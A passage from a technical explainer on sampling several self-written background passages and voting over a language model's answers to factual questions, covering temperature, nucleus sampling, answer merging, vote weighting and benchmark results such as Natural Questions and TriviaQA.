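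The printed samples, from a 20-billion-parameter model called UL2, show both useful and useless variation. When asked when daylight saving time started in the United States, the model wrote four recitations, and only one answered the question, giving 1918. The others covered its history in Britain, a general definition, and American practice without a date. When asked whether the bands Local H and For Against are both from the United States, the model gave four different cities for each band, placing Local H in San Diego, Los Angeles, Austin and Chicago. At least three of the four cities must be wrong for each band, but every recitation supports the correct answer, "yes".

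The main difficulty, according to Sun and colleagues, is that cautious sampling keeps wrong facts out of the recitations but also makes the recitations alike. They therefore vary the source that the model recites from rather than the wording. The model first samples several *passage hints*, each made up of a Wikipedia page title, the section headings and a paragraph number, such as "Child support — Compliance and enforcement issues — Enforcement — Paragraph #2". A program removes duplicate hints. The model then writes a passage for each remaining hint greedily, always taking the most likely next word, so only the choice of hints is random.

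An ordinary model cannot do this from a few examples, because its training text usually lacks the section headings. Sun and colleagues therefore trained PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion weights, further on Wikipedia passages with their hints and machine-written questions. This took about a day on 64 of Google's AI chips. With five examples in the prompt, exact match on Natural Questions rose from 28.7% with ordinary recitation to 32.2%. Some of that gain may come from the extra Wikipedia training rather than the variety.

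In this version, the reader gets all the passages together as one context and answers once, so there is no vote. Removing duplicates suits this setup, but it would distort a vote, because a far-fetched passage would count as much as one that the model would write half the time.

### Temperature

*Temperature* is the most common setting for controlling variation. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, give the formula, which for a temperature t above zero simplifies to

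P(word; t) = P(word)^(1/t) / Σ P(other word)^(1/t)

where the sum runs over all possible words, including the one in question. At t = 1, nothing changes. Take three words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At t = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model nearly always picks the favorite. At t = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and a word that the model considered unlikely now comes up about one time in five.

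Fastowski and colleagues tested how raising the temperature affects factual answers. For five models and three question sets, they took 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero, and asked each one ten times at every setting from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and the smaller Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. The experiment could only find harm, because it left out every question that the model got wrong at zero and might have got right with more variation. The answers were also at most five tokens long, and a hundred-word passage has many more places where the model could choose an unlikely word.

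A higher temperature doesn't always make answers more varied either. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 mostly changed Qwen-2.5-7B's reasoning rather than its answers. The model often gave the same answer in a different language, such as Chinese or Korean, and became worse at following instructions. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) found that temperature changes how much individual responses vary but rarely changes which answer wins the vote.

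The formula helps to explain this, because temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but never their order. If a wrong birthplace is the most likely next word at t = 0.5, it is still the most likely at t = 2, and with enough samples it still wins the vote. Over a whole passage the order can change, because many small choices combine. A different prompt can make another word the most likely. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives a reason to expect this for facts, since whether a model recalls a fact depends on the surface wording of the question.

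The effect of temperature also depends on how the prompt's examples are chosen. In *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025), raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.5 increased the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.557 to 0.636 when the examples were chosen to be representative, but barely changed it when they were random (0.596 and 0.591). The study also measured numerical error, so its task was probably quite different from recalling a name or a place.

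### Why current models vary so little

Newer models still have this problem. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. They studied 14 models and trace the lack of variety to two faults in the next-word probabilities. First, good words are mixed with bad ones far down the ranking, so a cutoff such as top-k or nucleus sampling either excludes good words or lets in bad ones. Second, the top few words take nearly all the probability, so a temperature high enough to bring out the rare good words also brings out many bad ones.

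These losses multiply over the length of a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved that changing the temperature alone cannot prevent them, even in a simplified model that ranks all the good words first. They measure variety as the effective number of valid texts the model produces, divided by the number that exist. If nearly every text has to be valid, each place where more than one word would work roughly halves the upper limit on variety, so three such places leave at most about an eighth of the possible variety. In their tests on open-ended writing, a language model judged validity by grammar and meaning, not by truth. True but rarely written facts are probably mixed in with false ones in much the same way, though these tests don't establish it.

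*Inside-Out*, by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), shows that repeatedly sampling answers to a factual question often fails to produce a correct one. The researchers sampled three open models at temperature 1, drawing 1,000 direct answers to each of about 1,700 questions. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Late samples were nearly all duplicates or very unlikely answers. For questions about authors, the last 200 samples from one model added only 0.003 to the total probability covered. For 9% of the questions, a classifier that uses the model's internal activity ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

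Those models answered without writing anything first. Gekhman and colleagues also tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and found that a reasoning trace before the answer raised coverage for all three, often by more as the number of samples grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, coverage nearly doubled in some comparisons. So background text itself makes answers more varied, and eight passages with one answer each should reach more facts than eight direct answers.

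Researchers have also proposed prompts that force more variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several, including prompting in several languages and *verbalized sampling*, in which the model lists possible responses and how likely each one is. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes having the model write a random string before it answers, or changing superficial features of the prompt from call to call. Much of this work aims at creative writing or random draws, where many answers are equally good. A factual question usually has one right answer, and the aim is to vary how the model reaches it. A random string may change which city a model names when asked to pick one at random, without changing its answer to where George Lopez was born.

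Varying the question itself seems closer to what is needed. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) had models answer several interpretations of each question and took a vote over the answers. On three question sets, the vote usually came close to or beat the best single interpretation. Voting across different models' answers to the same question mostly gave a result between those of the best and worst models.

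### What the extra contexts cost

Su and colleagues write that sampling several contexts "does not increase the inference cost", because the model generates them in parallel as one batch. This can be nearly true of waiting time, but it is not true of computation. To write one token, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Eight passages can share each fetch, so a batch of eight may finish almost as soon as a single passage if the hardware has spare capacity and no passage runs much longer than the rest. But the arithmetic still grows eightfold. On a busy server, the extra passages take up capacity that other requests could use, and a provider that charges by the token charges for all of them.

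In the recipe with ten examples, writing one passage and answering from it takes roughly 3,110 input tokens and 135 output tokens. This assumes 130 tokens for a 100-word passage, 15 for a question and 5 for an answer. The prompt for writing the passage contains ten questions with their passages, then the new question, for a total of 1,465 tokens. The prompt for answering contains ten examples that also include answers, then the new passage and question, for a total of 1,645 tokens.

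| Contexts (k) | Tokens written | Tokens read | Tokens read if the examples are processed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 3,110 | 3,110 |
| 8 | 1,080 | 24,880 | 4,125 |
| 20 | 2,700 | 62,200 | 5,865 |

A direct answer with ten short examples would require the model to read about 215 tokens and write about 5, so even a single context takes many more tokens. The last column applies when the software stores its work on the examples and reuses it for all k passages. This works for Su and colleagues' method, where the examples stay the same within a question. With clustering, every passage has its own examples, so the software saves work only by keeping each cluster's examples fixed and reusing them for later questions. Clustering also requires the model to first write a document for each training question, and Natural Questions has about 79,000 of them.

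Yu and colleagues estimate the computation by multiplying their model's 175 billion weights by the number of documents and by 55 tokens per document, which gives 9.6 × 10¹³ operations for ten documents. The total grows in proportion to the number of documents. The estimate leaves out reading the prompt, which, judging by the table, seems to take more computation than generating the documents unless the software reuses that work.

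*Decoding Memories* (2025) describes a way to reuse computation when several samples contain the same text. Lower temperatures produce more shared text and so save more computation, but the more alike the samples are, the less they add to a vote.

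## Turning the sampled contexts into one answer

The model answers the question from each passage it has written, and Su and colleagues return the most frequent answer. This only approximates the average over contexts that gives the method its name, and the two can select different answers. Counting also requires deciding which answers are the same, and for names, dates and places that decision can change which answer is returned.

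### From a sum over passages to a count

Let c be the passage that the model writes for a question q, and a the answer it gives after reading that passage. The probability of both is a product:

P(a, c | q) = P(c | q) × P(a | c, q)

One run produces only one passage, so the routes to an answer through different passages exclude one another. Their probabilities therefore add up to the sum behind context marginalisation:

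P(a | q) = Σ P(a | c, q) × P(c | q)

The sum runs over every passage the model could write. P(c | q), the probability of a passage, is a product with one factor per token. If the factors are typically 0.8, a passage of 130 tokens has a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, so no single passage contributes noticeably to the sum. P(a | c, q), the probability that the reader gives to the answer, is usually close to 1 for a birthplace that the passage states. If the passage names no birthplace, the reader spreads its probability over many places.

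Both terms also depend on the examples in the prompt. P(a | q) is therefore the probability that this two-call procedure produces the answer a, which can differ a lot from the probability that the model gives a when asked directly.

To estimate the sum, the model samples k passages and we average the reader's probabilities:

P(a | q) ≈ (1/k) Σ P(a | cᵢ, q)

P(c | q) no longer appears because the sampling already accounts for it. A version that takes less compute has the reader pick one answer for each passage at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, and counts how often the answer a comes up. This gives the same result on average, with some added noise.

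More samples reduce the noise but not the model's own mistakes. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the two. If the correct answer has a true probability p and we take n samples, the expected squared distance between its vote share and 1 is

p(1 − p)/n + (1 − p)²

For Mission Hills in the George Lopez example, setting p = 3/8 and n = 8 gives 0.03 for the first part and 0.39 for the second. Sampling more passages shrinks only the first part.

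### The vote with greedy answers

Su and colleagues simplify the procedure further. Their reader answers greedily, so only the passages are random. For a question q and k passages, the whole method is:

```
for i = 1 to k:
    c_i = a passage sampled from the model, given the examples and q
    a_i = the answer the model writes greedily, given the examples, c_i and q
return the answer that occurs most often among a_1, ..., a_k
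```

Both prompts use the same ten examples, because Su and colleagues argue that examples similar to the question help with reading as well as writing. For a question about the current director of the US Mint, an example about the director of the FBI is more useful than one about the number of episodes of *Dragon Ball Z*.

The vote comes from self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write several lines of reasoning for one problem, each ending in an answer, and returned the most common answer. They described this as marginalising over the reasoning, which plays the role that the context plays here. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

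In one example from Wang, Wei and colleagues, which is close to a knowledge-intensive question, the model was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. With greedy reasoning, it answered yes. Two sampled lines of reasoning led to the correct answer, Albany, New York, and one of them gave populations of about 88,000 and 95,000. The researchers note that the comparison is right even though the figures are not exact. They also tested the model on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article, without giving it any documents. Exact match was 27.1% for direct answers, 28.9% with one greedy line of reasoning and 33.8% with the vote.

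In self-consistency, the model samples the answer along with the reasoning, so the vote share estimates the sum, apart from any changes the sampling settings make to the probabilities. With greedy answers, the vote share may not estimate the sum.

### When the vote and the average disagree

Suppose that a question has two candidate answers, x and y, and that the model writes two kinds of passage.

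| Kind of passage | Share of passages | Reader's probability for x | Reader's probability for y | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 60% | 0.51 | 0.49 | x |
| Specific | 40% | 0.05 | 0.95 | y |

The vote tends towards x, which wins 60% of the passages. The sum over contexts gives

P(x | q) = 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.326

P(y | q) = 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.674

so the average favors y by two to one. The greedy vote treats a near tie and a near certainty as one vote each.

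More passages make this worse. With eight passages, x wins outright 59% of the time and ties 23%. With 100, it wins about 97% of the time. Su and colleagues write that as k grows, their vote converges to the answer that full marginalisation would give. That holds if the reader samples its answers, but it can fail if the reader answers greedily, as it does here.

The two rules agree if the reader is nearly certain every time. If it always gives its chosen answer a probability of at least 1 − ε, counting that answer as a full vote changes each candidate's vote share by at most ε, so the winner stays the same whenever its lead is more than 2ε. In the Lopez example the lead is one vote in eight, or 12.5 points, so the reader would have to be about 94% certain of each answer for this guarantee to apply. The rules also agree in the long run if there are only two possible answers and the reader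 is equally certain whichever it picks.

In practice, the danger comes from passages that don't answer the question, like the two Lopez passages that don't give a birthplace. The reader probably didn't give "Canada" or "Castle Hill" a high probability, but each counted as much in the vote as a birthplace copied from the text.

Greedy answers have an advantage when k is small. If the reader assigns probability 0.6 to the correct answer and 0.4 to a single wrong answer under every passage, one greedy answer will be correct. In a vote over eight sampled answers, the wrong answer would win 17% of the time and tie 23% of the time.

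One way to keep the reader's certainty is to score every candidate under every passage. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) do this for reasoning in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*. For Lopez, this would mean scoring five birthplaces under each of eight passages and adding up the eight probabilities for each birthplace. In the example with x and y, it would select y given enough passages. Their full method, which also changes how the model samples its reasoning, had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared in all twelve combinations of model and test set. The tests covered mathematics, science and programming, so the benefit for factual recall is unknown. Scoring also requires the model's probabilities for answers it did not write, which some commercial services do not provide.

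### What nucleus sampling does to the weights

The derivation assumes that the model draws its passages from P(c | q). Nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, instead trims and rescales the probabilities at every word, and over a whole passage the rescaling accumulates. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the total probabilities of the kept words at each step, a passage made only of kept words has the new probability

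P′(c | q) = P(c | q) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)

where T is the number of tokens. Any other passage has probability zero.

Suppose two passages are equally likely under the original model. The first has 10 places where the kept words have a total probability of 0.92, the second has 40, and the trimming removes almost nothing elsewhere. The trimming makes the first passage 2.3 times as likely as before and the second 28 times, so the second now turns up about 12 times as often as the first. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) attributes the analysis of this distortion to Kempton and Burrell, who found that its variation between texts matters, rather than its average size. A factor common to all passages would cancel out of the vote.

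Trimming can also remove the right answer completely if a wrong one reaches the threshold by itself. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) found that nucleus sampling cuts too much in this situation, where most of the probability is on a few words. It also says that it is very difficult to work out which kinds of whole texts such methods exclude.

In principle, we could undo the rescaling by giving each passage a weight of m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T, but this can't account for passages that the model can no longer write. The weights would vary widely, so a few passages could decide the result. *HyPER* (2026) treats voting over sampled reasoning similarly, using length and a confidence score as rough substitutes for exact weights.

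The other option is to trim less. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) points out that the best settings in the self-consistency experiments were those closest to unmodified sampling, and suggests that unmodified sampling might do better still. This is less clear for hundred-word passages, because trimming less raises the risk of drawing false words.

### How much eight passages can settle

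Suppose the vote shares in the Lopez example exactly match the model's long-run shares. If the model wrote eight new passages, Mission Hills would win outright only 49% of the time, tie for first 18% of the time, and lose 33% of the time.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a general lower bound on the chance that a vote returns the most probable answer. With A possible answers and a lead of γ for the most probable one, the chance is at least

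1 − (A − 1) × e^(−kγ²/2)

For the Lopez shares, A is 5 and γ is 1/8. At k = 8 the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing, and it reaches 95% only at 561 passages. The bound is cautious, and a normal approximation gives a little over 100. Eight passages are too few when the leading answers have similar shares, but they are often enough when one answer has most of the probability. If Mission Hills had a long-run share of 80%, it would get at least five of eight votes 94% of the time.

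The three passages that give Mission Hills as Lopez's birthplace agree on little else, and passages 6 and 7 contradict each other about where Lopez's parents came from. The vote keeps only the birthplace.

The vote also discards agreement on other matters. Passages 3, 5 and 8 all name his grandmother as Benita Gutierrez, a factory worker, but led to three different answers about his birthplace. The vote therefore does not support the other statements in a winning passage. A system that showed the user passage 7 to explain "Mission Hills" would wrongly imply that the vote had confirmed the passage's account of a Texan family.

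### Which answers count as the same

Mission Hills is within Los Angeles, so the reader's two "Los Angeles" answers do not exactly contradict "Mission Hills". The result depends on how a program treats these overlapping answers and whether it counts the reader's guesses.

| Counting rule | Votes | Result | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count identical answers | Mission Hills 3, Los Angeles 2, three others 1 each | Mission Hills | right |
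| Count a neighbourhood as its city | Los Angeles 5, three others 1 each | Los Angeles | wrong |
| Require more than half of the votes | same as for identical answers | no answer | wrong |
| Leave out passages that give no birthplace | Mission Hills 3, Los Angeles 2, San Fernando 1 | Mission Hills | right |
| Count the birthplaces in the passages themselves | Mission Hills 3, three others 1 each | Mission Hills | right |

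The last rule counts Inglewood separately from Los Angeles because Inglewood is its own city. The reader probably answered "Los Angeles" from passage 5 because Lopez also grows up there in that passage.

Answers that give the same date in different formats should be merged. For another question in Su and colleagues' paper, about when the next *Deadpool* film comes out, the answers from different passages include "May 18, 2018", "date21-May-2018", "May 29, 2019" and "16th May 2018". The vote returned the accepted answer, May 18, 2018. A program should remove the stray word "date" and put all dates into one format, so that "18 May 2018" would count as a vote for "May 18, 2018". It should not merge different dates just because they are close.

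Without such merging, a correct answer can lose because its votes are split. For example, eight passages about *The Object of My Affection* might lead to "Jennifer Aniston" twice, "Jen Aniston" twice, "Lisa Kudrow" three times and "Paul Rudd" once. If only identical strings are counted together, Kudrow wins, although half of the answers name Aniston.

Su and colleagues describe normalising answers only as a step in exact-match scoring. It makes sense to normalise them before the vote too, but that would not group "Jen" with "Jennifer". Grouping those requires a list of aliases or a second language model. *D-Mem* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, uses a model to group three answers by meaning. Its prompt gives "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" as an example of a match, and requires the model to return one of the original answers word for word.

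*ZoomGain* (2026), a paper on questions about images, uses a stricter rule that also suits factual questions well. It joins answers only if they are interchangeable for the exact question asked. "Mission Hills" and "Los Angeles" therefore stay separate for "Where was George Lopez born?", but they support the same answer to "Was George Lopez born in California?"

In an experiment, the program that merges answers must not use the list of accepted ones. The TriviaQA list for the film question includes "Jen Aniston" as an alias. Merging votes with this list would combine variants of the correct name but not variants of wrong names, which would make voting look more accurate than it is. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) avoids this by normalising the answers before grouping them, without using the reference answer.

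Five of the eight Lopez answers are compatible with Los Angeles and six with California, so merging towards the more general answer increases support but makes the answer less informative. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) make use of this in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. When they asked ChatGPT for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils, it gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. A vote over these has no winner, but all three give the same year, which is correct. Their method uses a language model to return whatever the sampled answers have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

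To score such answers fairly, they extended the EntityQuestions set with lists of accepted answers from specific to general, such as Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. Scored this way, their method was nearly 20 points more accurate on average than standard ways of generating an answer. Part of that gain comes from giving easier answers, so they also measured how informative the answers were. For Lopez, the method would probably fail if it used all eight answers, because with "Canada" included they have almost nothing in common. It would have to exclude stray answers first, and would then return "Los Angeles", which is true but less specific.

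A program can also measure how similar the answers are instead of deciding which ones are equal. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, turn each answer into a vector, average the vectors, and return the answer closest to the average. On SciQ, a set of short science questions, their simplest version scored 65.6% against 64.4% for plain voting with one small model, and 59.5% against 58.8% with another. These gains are small, and relying on similarity is risky for factual questions because two neighbouring towns are likely to have similar vectors even though only one can be a person's birthplace.

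### Ties and blank answers

The voting formula does not select a winner when two answers tie. Many programs return whichever tied answer came first, which is harmless if the passages are in random order, but not if, for example, the first passage always comes from the best prompt. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) scores a tie as the expected result of a random draw, so a two-way tie that includes the correct answer counts as half right. This rule is good for experiments because the score does not depend on luck. A working system has to return an answer, so it could break the tie by sampling another passage or comparing the reader's probabilities for the tied answers. An odd number of passages rules out ties only if there are just two possible answers and no blanks.

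A stricter rule gives no answer unless one candidate has more than half the votes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) uses this rule for legal documents and counts a missing decision as an error. For open factual questions, the rule would discard many correct answers that have only a plurality, as with Lopez. However, a user may prefer no answer to a weakly supported one.

Blank answers arise when the reader declines to answer or the output breaks off too early. *KohakuRAG* (Yeh, Ku and colleagues, 2026) removes blanks before counting votes and returns a blank only if every run was blank. The system answers technical questions from retrieved documents, and its most common failure was declining to answer when the evidence was there. Voting over nine runs with this filter added 1.2 points.

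For self-written passages, the same approach would mean letting the reader reply "not stated". The two Lopez passages without a birthplace would then drop out, and Mission Hills would have three of six votes. However, a few confident inventions could decide the result. If the reader replies "not stated" for seven passages and "Castle Hill" for one, dropping the "not stated" replies gives Castle Hill 100% of the vote. It is safer to ignore these replies when choosing the winner but include them in the total when reporting the vote share, which would be one eighth here.

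### Giving some votes more weight

Sampling already accounts for the P(c | q) in the formula, because more probable passages are drawn more often. Weighting each vote by the probability of its passage would count that probability twice. In an example from Wang, Deng and colleagues, three lines of reasoning with a probability of 0.2 each lead to answer a, and one with a probability of 0.4 leads to answer b, so the true totals are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. Weighting the sampled votes has the same effect, on average, as squaring each probability before adding, which gives 0.12 for a and 0.16 for b and reverses the order.

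Differences in passage length make this problem worse. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token passage is about 800 times as probable as a 130-token one, so weighting votes by probability would give it about 800 times the weight just because it is shorter.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of weighting on GSM8K with PaLM. Weighting each vote by the full probability of its reasoning and answer gave 59.9% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for plain voting and 56.5% for a single greedy answer. Correcting for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities raised accuracy to 74.1%. The corrected weights were nearly equal across samples, so they hardly changed the vote. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that later attempts to weight votes by confidence did not reliably beat plain voting either.

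Probabilities can be used correctly if each distinct text counts only once. Zhou and colleagues remove duplicates and add up the probabilities of the remaining lines of reasoning for each answer. In mathematics, their full method, which also discards improbable reasoning, needed at most half as many samples as plain voting for the same accuracy. The approach is less promising for background passages. According to their formula, the error shrinks more slowly the more different texts lead to the same answer, and a hundred-word passage about Lopez has an enormous number of possible wordings. Eight of them cover almost none of the total probability. (Retrieved passages are a different case, because a search program does not draw them in proportion to any probability, and they may need weights of their own.)

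### Answers that are too long to count

Voting works for a birthplace because different passages can lead to the same answer in the same words. If the question asks for an account of Lopez's childhood, the eight answers will almost certainly all be worded differently, so each gets one vote.

Bertsch and colleagues show how to extend the vote to such cases. They treat it as an instance of *minimum Bayes risk*, a rule from decision theory that selects the answer with the lowest expected error. For sampled answers a₁ to a_k, it returns the candidate a with the highest total

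Σ G(aᵢ, a)

where G measures how well two answers agree. If G is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the total is the number of votes. Replacing G with a measure of similarity gives a rule that also works for paragraphs. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026), for example, combines similarity of meaning with the overlap in wording.

The rule has the same weaknesses as the similarity measure it uses. Bertsch and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which selecting by a learned similarity score led to more errors in names and numbers, because the score was not sensitive enough to them. This is a serious problem for factual text. Two accounts of Lopez's childhood that differ only in the town of his birth are nearly identical by most measures, so the rule gives the true one little advantage.

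*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) describes a method that writes a new answer instead of selecting an existing one. The model first produces several lines of reasoning, then writes one answer token by token, multiplying each token's probabilities under the different lines. This favors tokens that are plausible under all of them.

Multiplying probabilities across lines of reasoning can favor a different word than averaging them. Suppose one word has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under two lines of reasoning, while another has 0.4 under both. The first word has the higher average (0.5 against 0.4) but the lower product (0.09 against 0.16), because a low probability under one line of reasoning can outweigh a high probability under another. Arzhantsev and colleagues reduce this effect by multiplying within groups of reasoning and adding across the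 groups.

In their tests, this method worked best for writing programs, where two correct solutions rarely have the same text. In mathematics, where a program can check whether two final answers are equal, it did almost as well as majority voting.

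## Measuring what the vote gains

A vote raises accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it introduces. Su and colleagues' published scores for their 530-billion-parameter model suggest that it corrects many more. The table gives exact-match scores as percentages.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no context | 23.0 | 55.3 | 23.6 |
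| One generated context | 29.5 | 56.3 | 28.3 |
| Eight generated contexts with a vote | 42.0 | 68.6 | 41.8 |

The first context adds 6.5, 1.0 and 4.7 points. The vote then adds another 12.5, 12.3 and 13.5, which is 66%, 92% and 74% of the total gain. On Natural Questions, the vote yields about 450 more correct answers out of 3,610, far more than chance variation in the choice of test questions could explain.

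These were strong results in 2022 for a model without documents. The best closed-book system in Su and colleagues' comparison, an 11-billion-weight model trained on the question sets, scored 34.8%, 51.0% and 40.8%. They also called their TriviaQA score on par with open-book systems, citing 68.0% for one called RAG. However, *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) gives 56.8% for RAG on the standard TriviaQA test set, so the 68.0% probably comes from a different set of questions. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Su and colleagues' model was not trained to follow instructions or reason, and a vote may add much less to a current model.

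### Smaller readers and more contexts

Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reader of only 357 million weights. Each cell shows the score with one context and then with eight.

| Writer | Reader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 357 million | 22.9 → 25.7 | 28.5 → 33.4 | 26.2 → 29.6 |
| 530 billion | 357 million | 26.3 → 28.9 | 36.3 → 45.7 | 31.2 → 34.0 |
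| 530 billion | 530 billion | 29.5 → 42.0 | 56.3 → 68.6 | 28.3 → 41.8 |

The vote helps in every row, but with a small reader it adds only about three points on two of the three sets, even when the largest model writes the passages. A better reader apparently gains much more from the same variety of passages.

The largest gains look less certain because the 530-billion-weight reader scored unexpectedly low with only one passage. Given one passage from the largest model, a reader with 1.3 billion weights scored 31.4% on Natural Questions and 37.3% on WebQuestions, while the 530-billion-weight reader scored 29.5% and 28.3%. A model 400 times larger should not be worse at reading a short passage, so something else probably lowered its scores, perhaps the form of its answers. If it had matched the smaller reader with one passage, the vote would have added 10.6 points on Natural Questions and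 only 4.5 on WebQuestions. On TriviaQA, scores rise with the size of the reader, as expected, so the 12.3-point gain there is the most trustworthy of the three.

Su and colleagues also varied the number of contexts from 1 to 64, using the 357-million-weight model as both writer and reader. Accuracy rose, then levelled off. This shows only that the winning answers had stopped changing, though they take it as a sign that the vote was approaching the full average over contexts. They did not publish a curve for the largest model, which gained the most.

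### The missing comparison

The model can answer with or without writing background text first, and with or without a vote. Su and colleagues report three of these four combinations. They did not test a vote over answers sampled without background text.

Without this fourth score, we can't say how much of the gain comes from voting. If voting over direct answers scored 24% on Natural Questions, voting alone would add one point, and background text would add 18 points to a method that already votes. If it scored 35.5%, voting would add 12.5 points with or without background text. The published scores are consistent with both cases, so they support the claim that voting accounts for most of the gain only when background text is added first and voting second.

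Voting over direct answers may score low, because a greedy direct answer is usually the model's most probable short answer, and a vote over many sampled answers converges on the most probable one too. The two can differ because greedy decoding picks one word at a time. If four people named John each have a probability of 0.1 and Robert Smith has 0.3, greedy decoding starts with "John", which has a total of 0.4, and ends with an answer that has only 0.1, while a vote would return Robert Smith. Such cases probably aren't common enough to add 12 points, but confirming that requires running the test.

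The single-context score has a similar problem. If Su and colleagues sampled the single passage at random, as they sampled the eight, it would contain more unlikely words than a greedily decoded passage. Part of the vote's gain would then only make up for accuracy lost through sampling.

### When the examples contain the answer

The direct answers and the context-based answers also came from different prompts. For direct answers, Su and colleagues gave their small models 64 example questions with answers, apparently drawn at random. For context-based answers, they used the ten training questions most similar to the test question, each with its passage and answer. Better examples could explain some of the gain that Su and colleagues attribute to background text.

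Such examples can contain information the model needs. In the "Peanuts" prompt described earlier, the necessary date appears in two of the example passages and two of the example questions. One of those questions begins "October 2, 1950 saw the debut of what comic strip".

The examples may often contain the answer itself. Lewis and colleagues checked 1,000 test questions from each set by hand and found a training question with the same meaning and answer for 32.5% in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. Of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matches the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Su and colleagues' search program would very likely pick that training question, and the reader would then see it with its answer, Jason Marsden, just before the test question.

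To test how well copying alone works, Lewis and colleagues built a system that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. It can't give an answer that isn't in its training data, yet it scores close to Su and colleagues' smallest model.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 28.9 | 26.4 |
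| 357-million-weight model, one generated context | 22.9 | 28.5 | 26.2 |
| 357-million-weight model, direct answer | 3.9 | 11.7 | 11.0 |

The most likely explanation is that the small reader mostly copied answers from its examples. Another result from Su and colleagues supports this. When they replaced the generated passage with the passage belonging to the most similar training question, the small reader's scores rose to 25.1%, 32.2% and 28.3%.

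The effect of copying is harder to judge for the largest model. Its direct answers on TriviaQA were right 55.3% of the time, so it clearly knew a great deal. On Natural Questions, though, its score with one context was less than three points above that of the copying system. Copying might also inflate the gain from voting. All eight prompts contain the same ten examples, so an answer in the examples is available in every run. A misleading passage may lead the reader to a different answer in one run, but a vote over all eight would tend to restore the answer from the examples. The vote would then appear to correct fabricated content, although the correct answer came from the examples in the prompt.

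Scoring the duplicated questions separately would settle the matter, and Lewis and colleagues published their labels so that others could do this. On Natural Questions, an 11-billion-weight closed-book model got 77.2% of the duplicated questions right, but only 9.4% of those whose answers never occur in the training set. An experimenter could also remove duplicates from the examples, but a program that compares wording would miss some of them. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) notes that TriviaQA questions vary a lot in vocabulary and sentence structure. For example, one question asks which North Sea island was home to both St Aidan and St Cuthbert, while its training counterpart asks where Aidan founded a monastery in 653 and hints that a folk-rock band has the same name as the island.

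### Votes over recitations

Sun and colleagues' experiments mostly avoid this problem because they used the same few examples for every question in a set. Their gains are also smaller. On Natural Questions with five examples, voting over 20 recitations scored 2.9 to 4.4 points higher than direct answering for each of four models. The weakest model, UL2, rose from 10.2% to 14.2%, and the strongest, OpenAI's Codex, rose from 31.5% to 35.8%.

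On the first 1,024 TriviaQA questions, they also reported how often a single recitation led to the right answer and how often at least one of the 20 did. These figures separate the effect of reciting from the effect of voting.

| Model | Direct answer | One recitation, on average | Vote over 20 | Right answer among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion weights) | 48.7 | 45.7 | 53.4 | 73.2 |
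| OPT (30 billion weights) | 45.9 | 42.6 | 49.0 | 69.1 |

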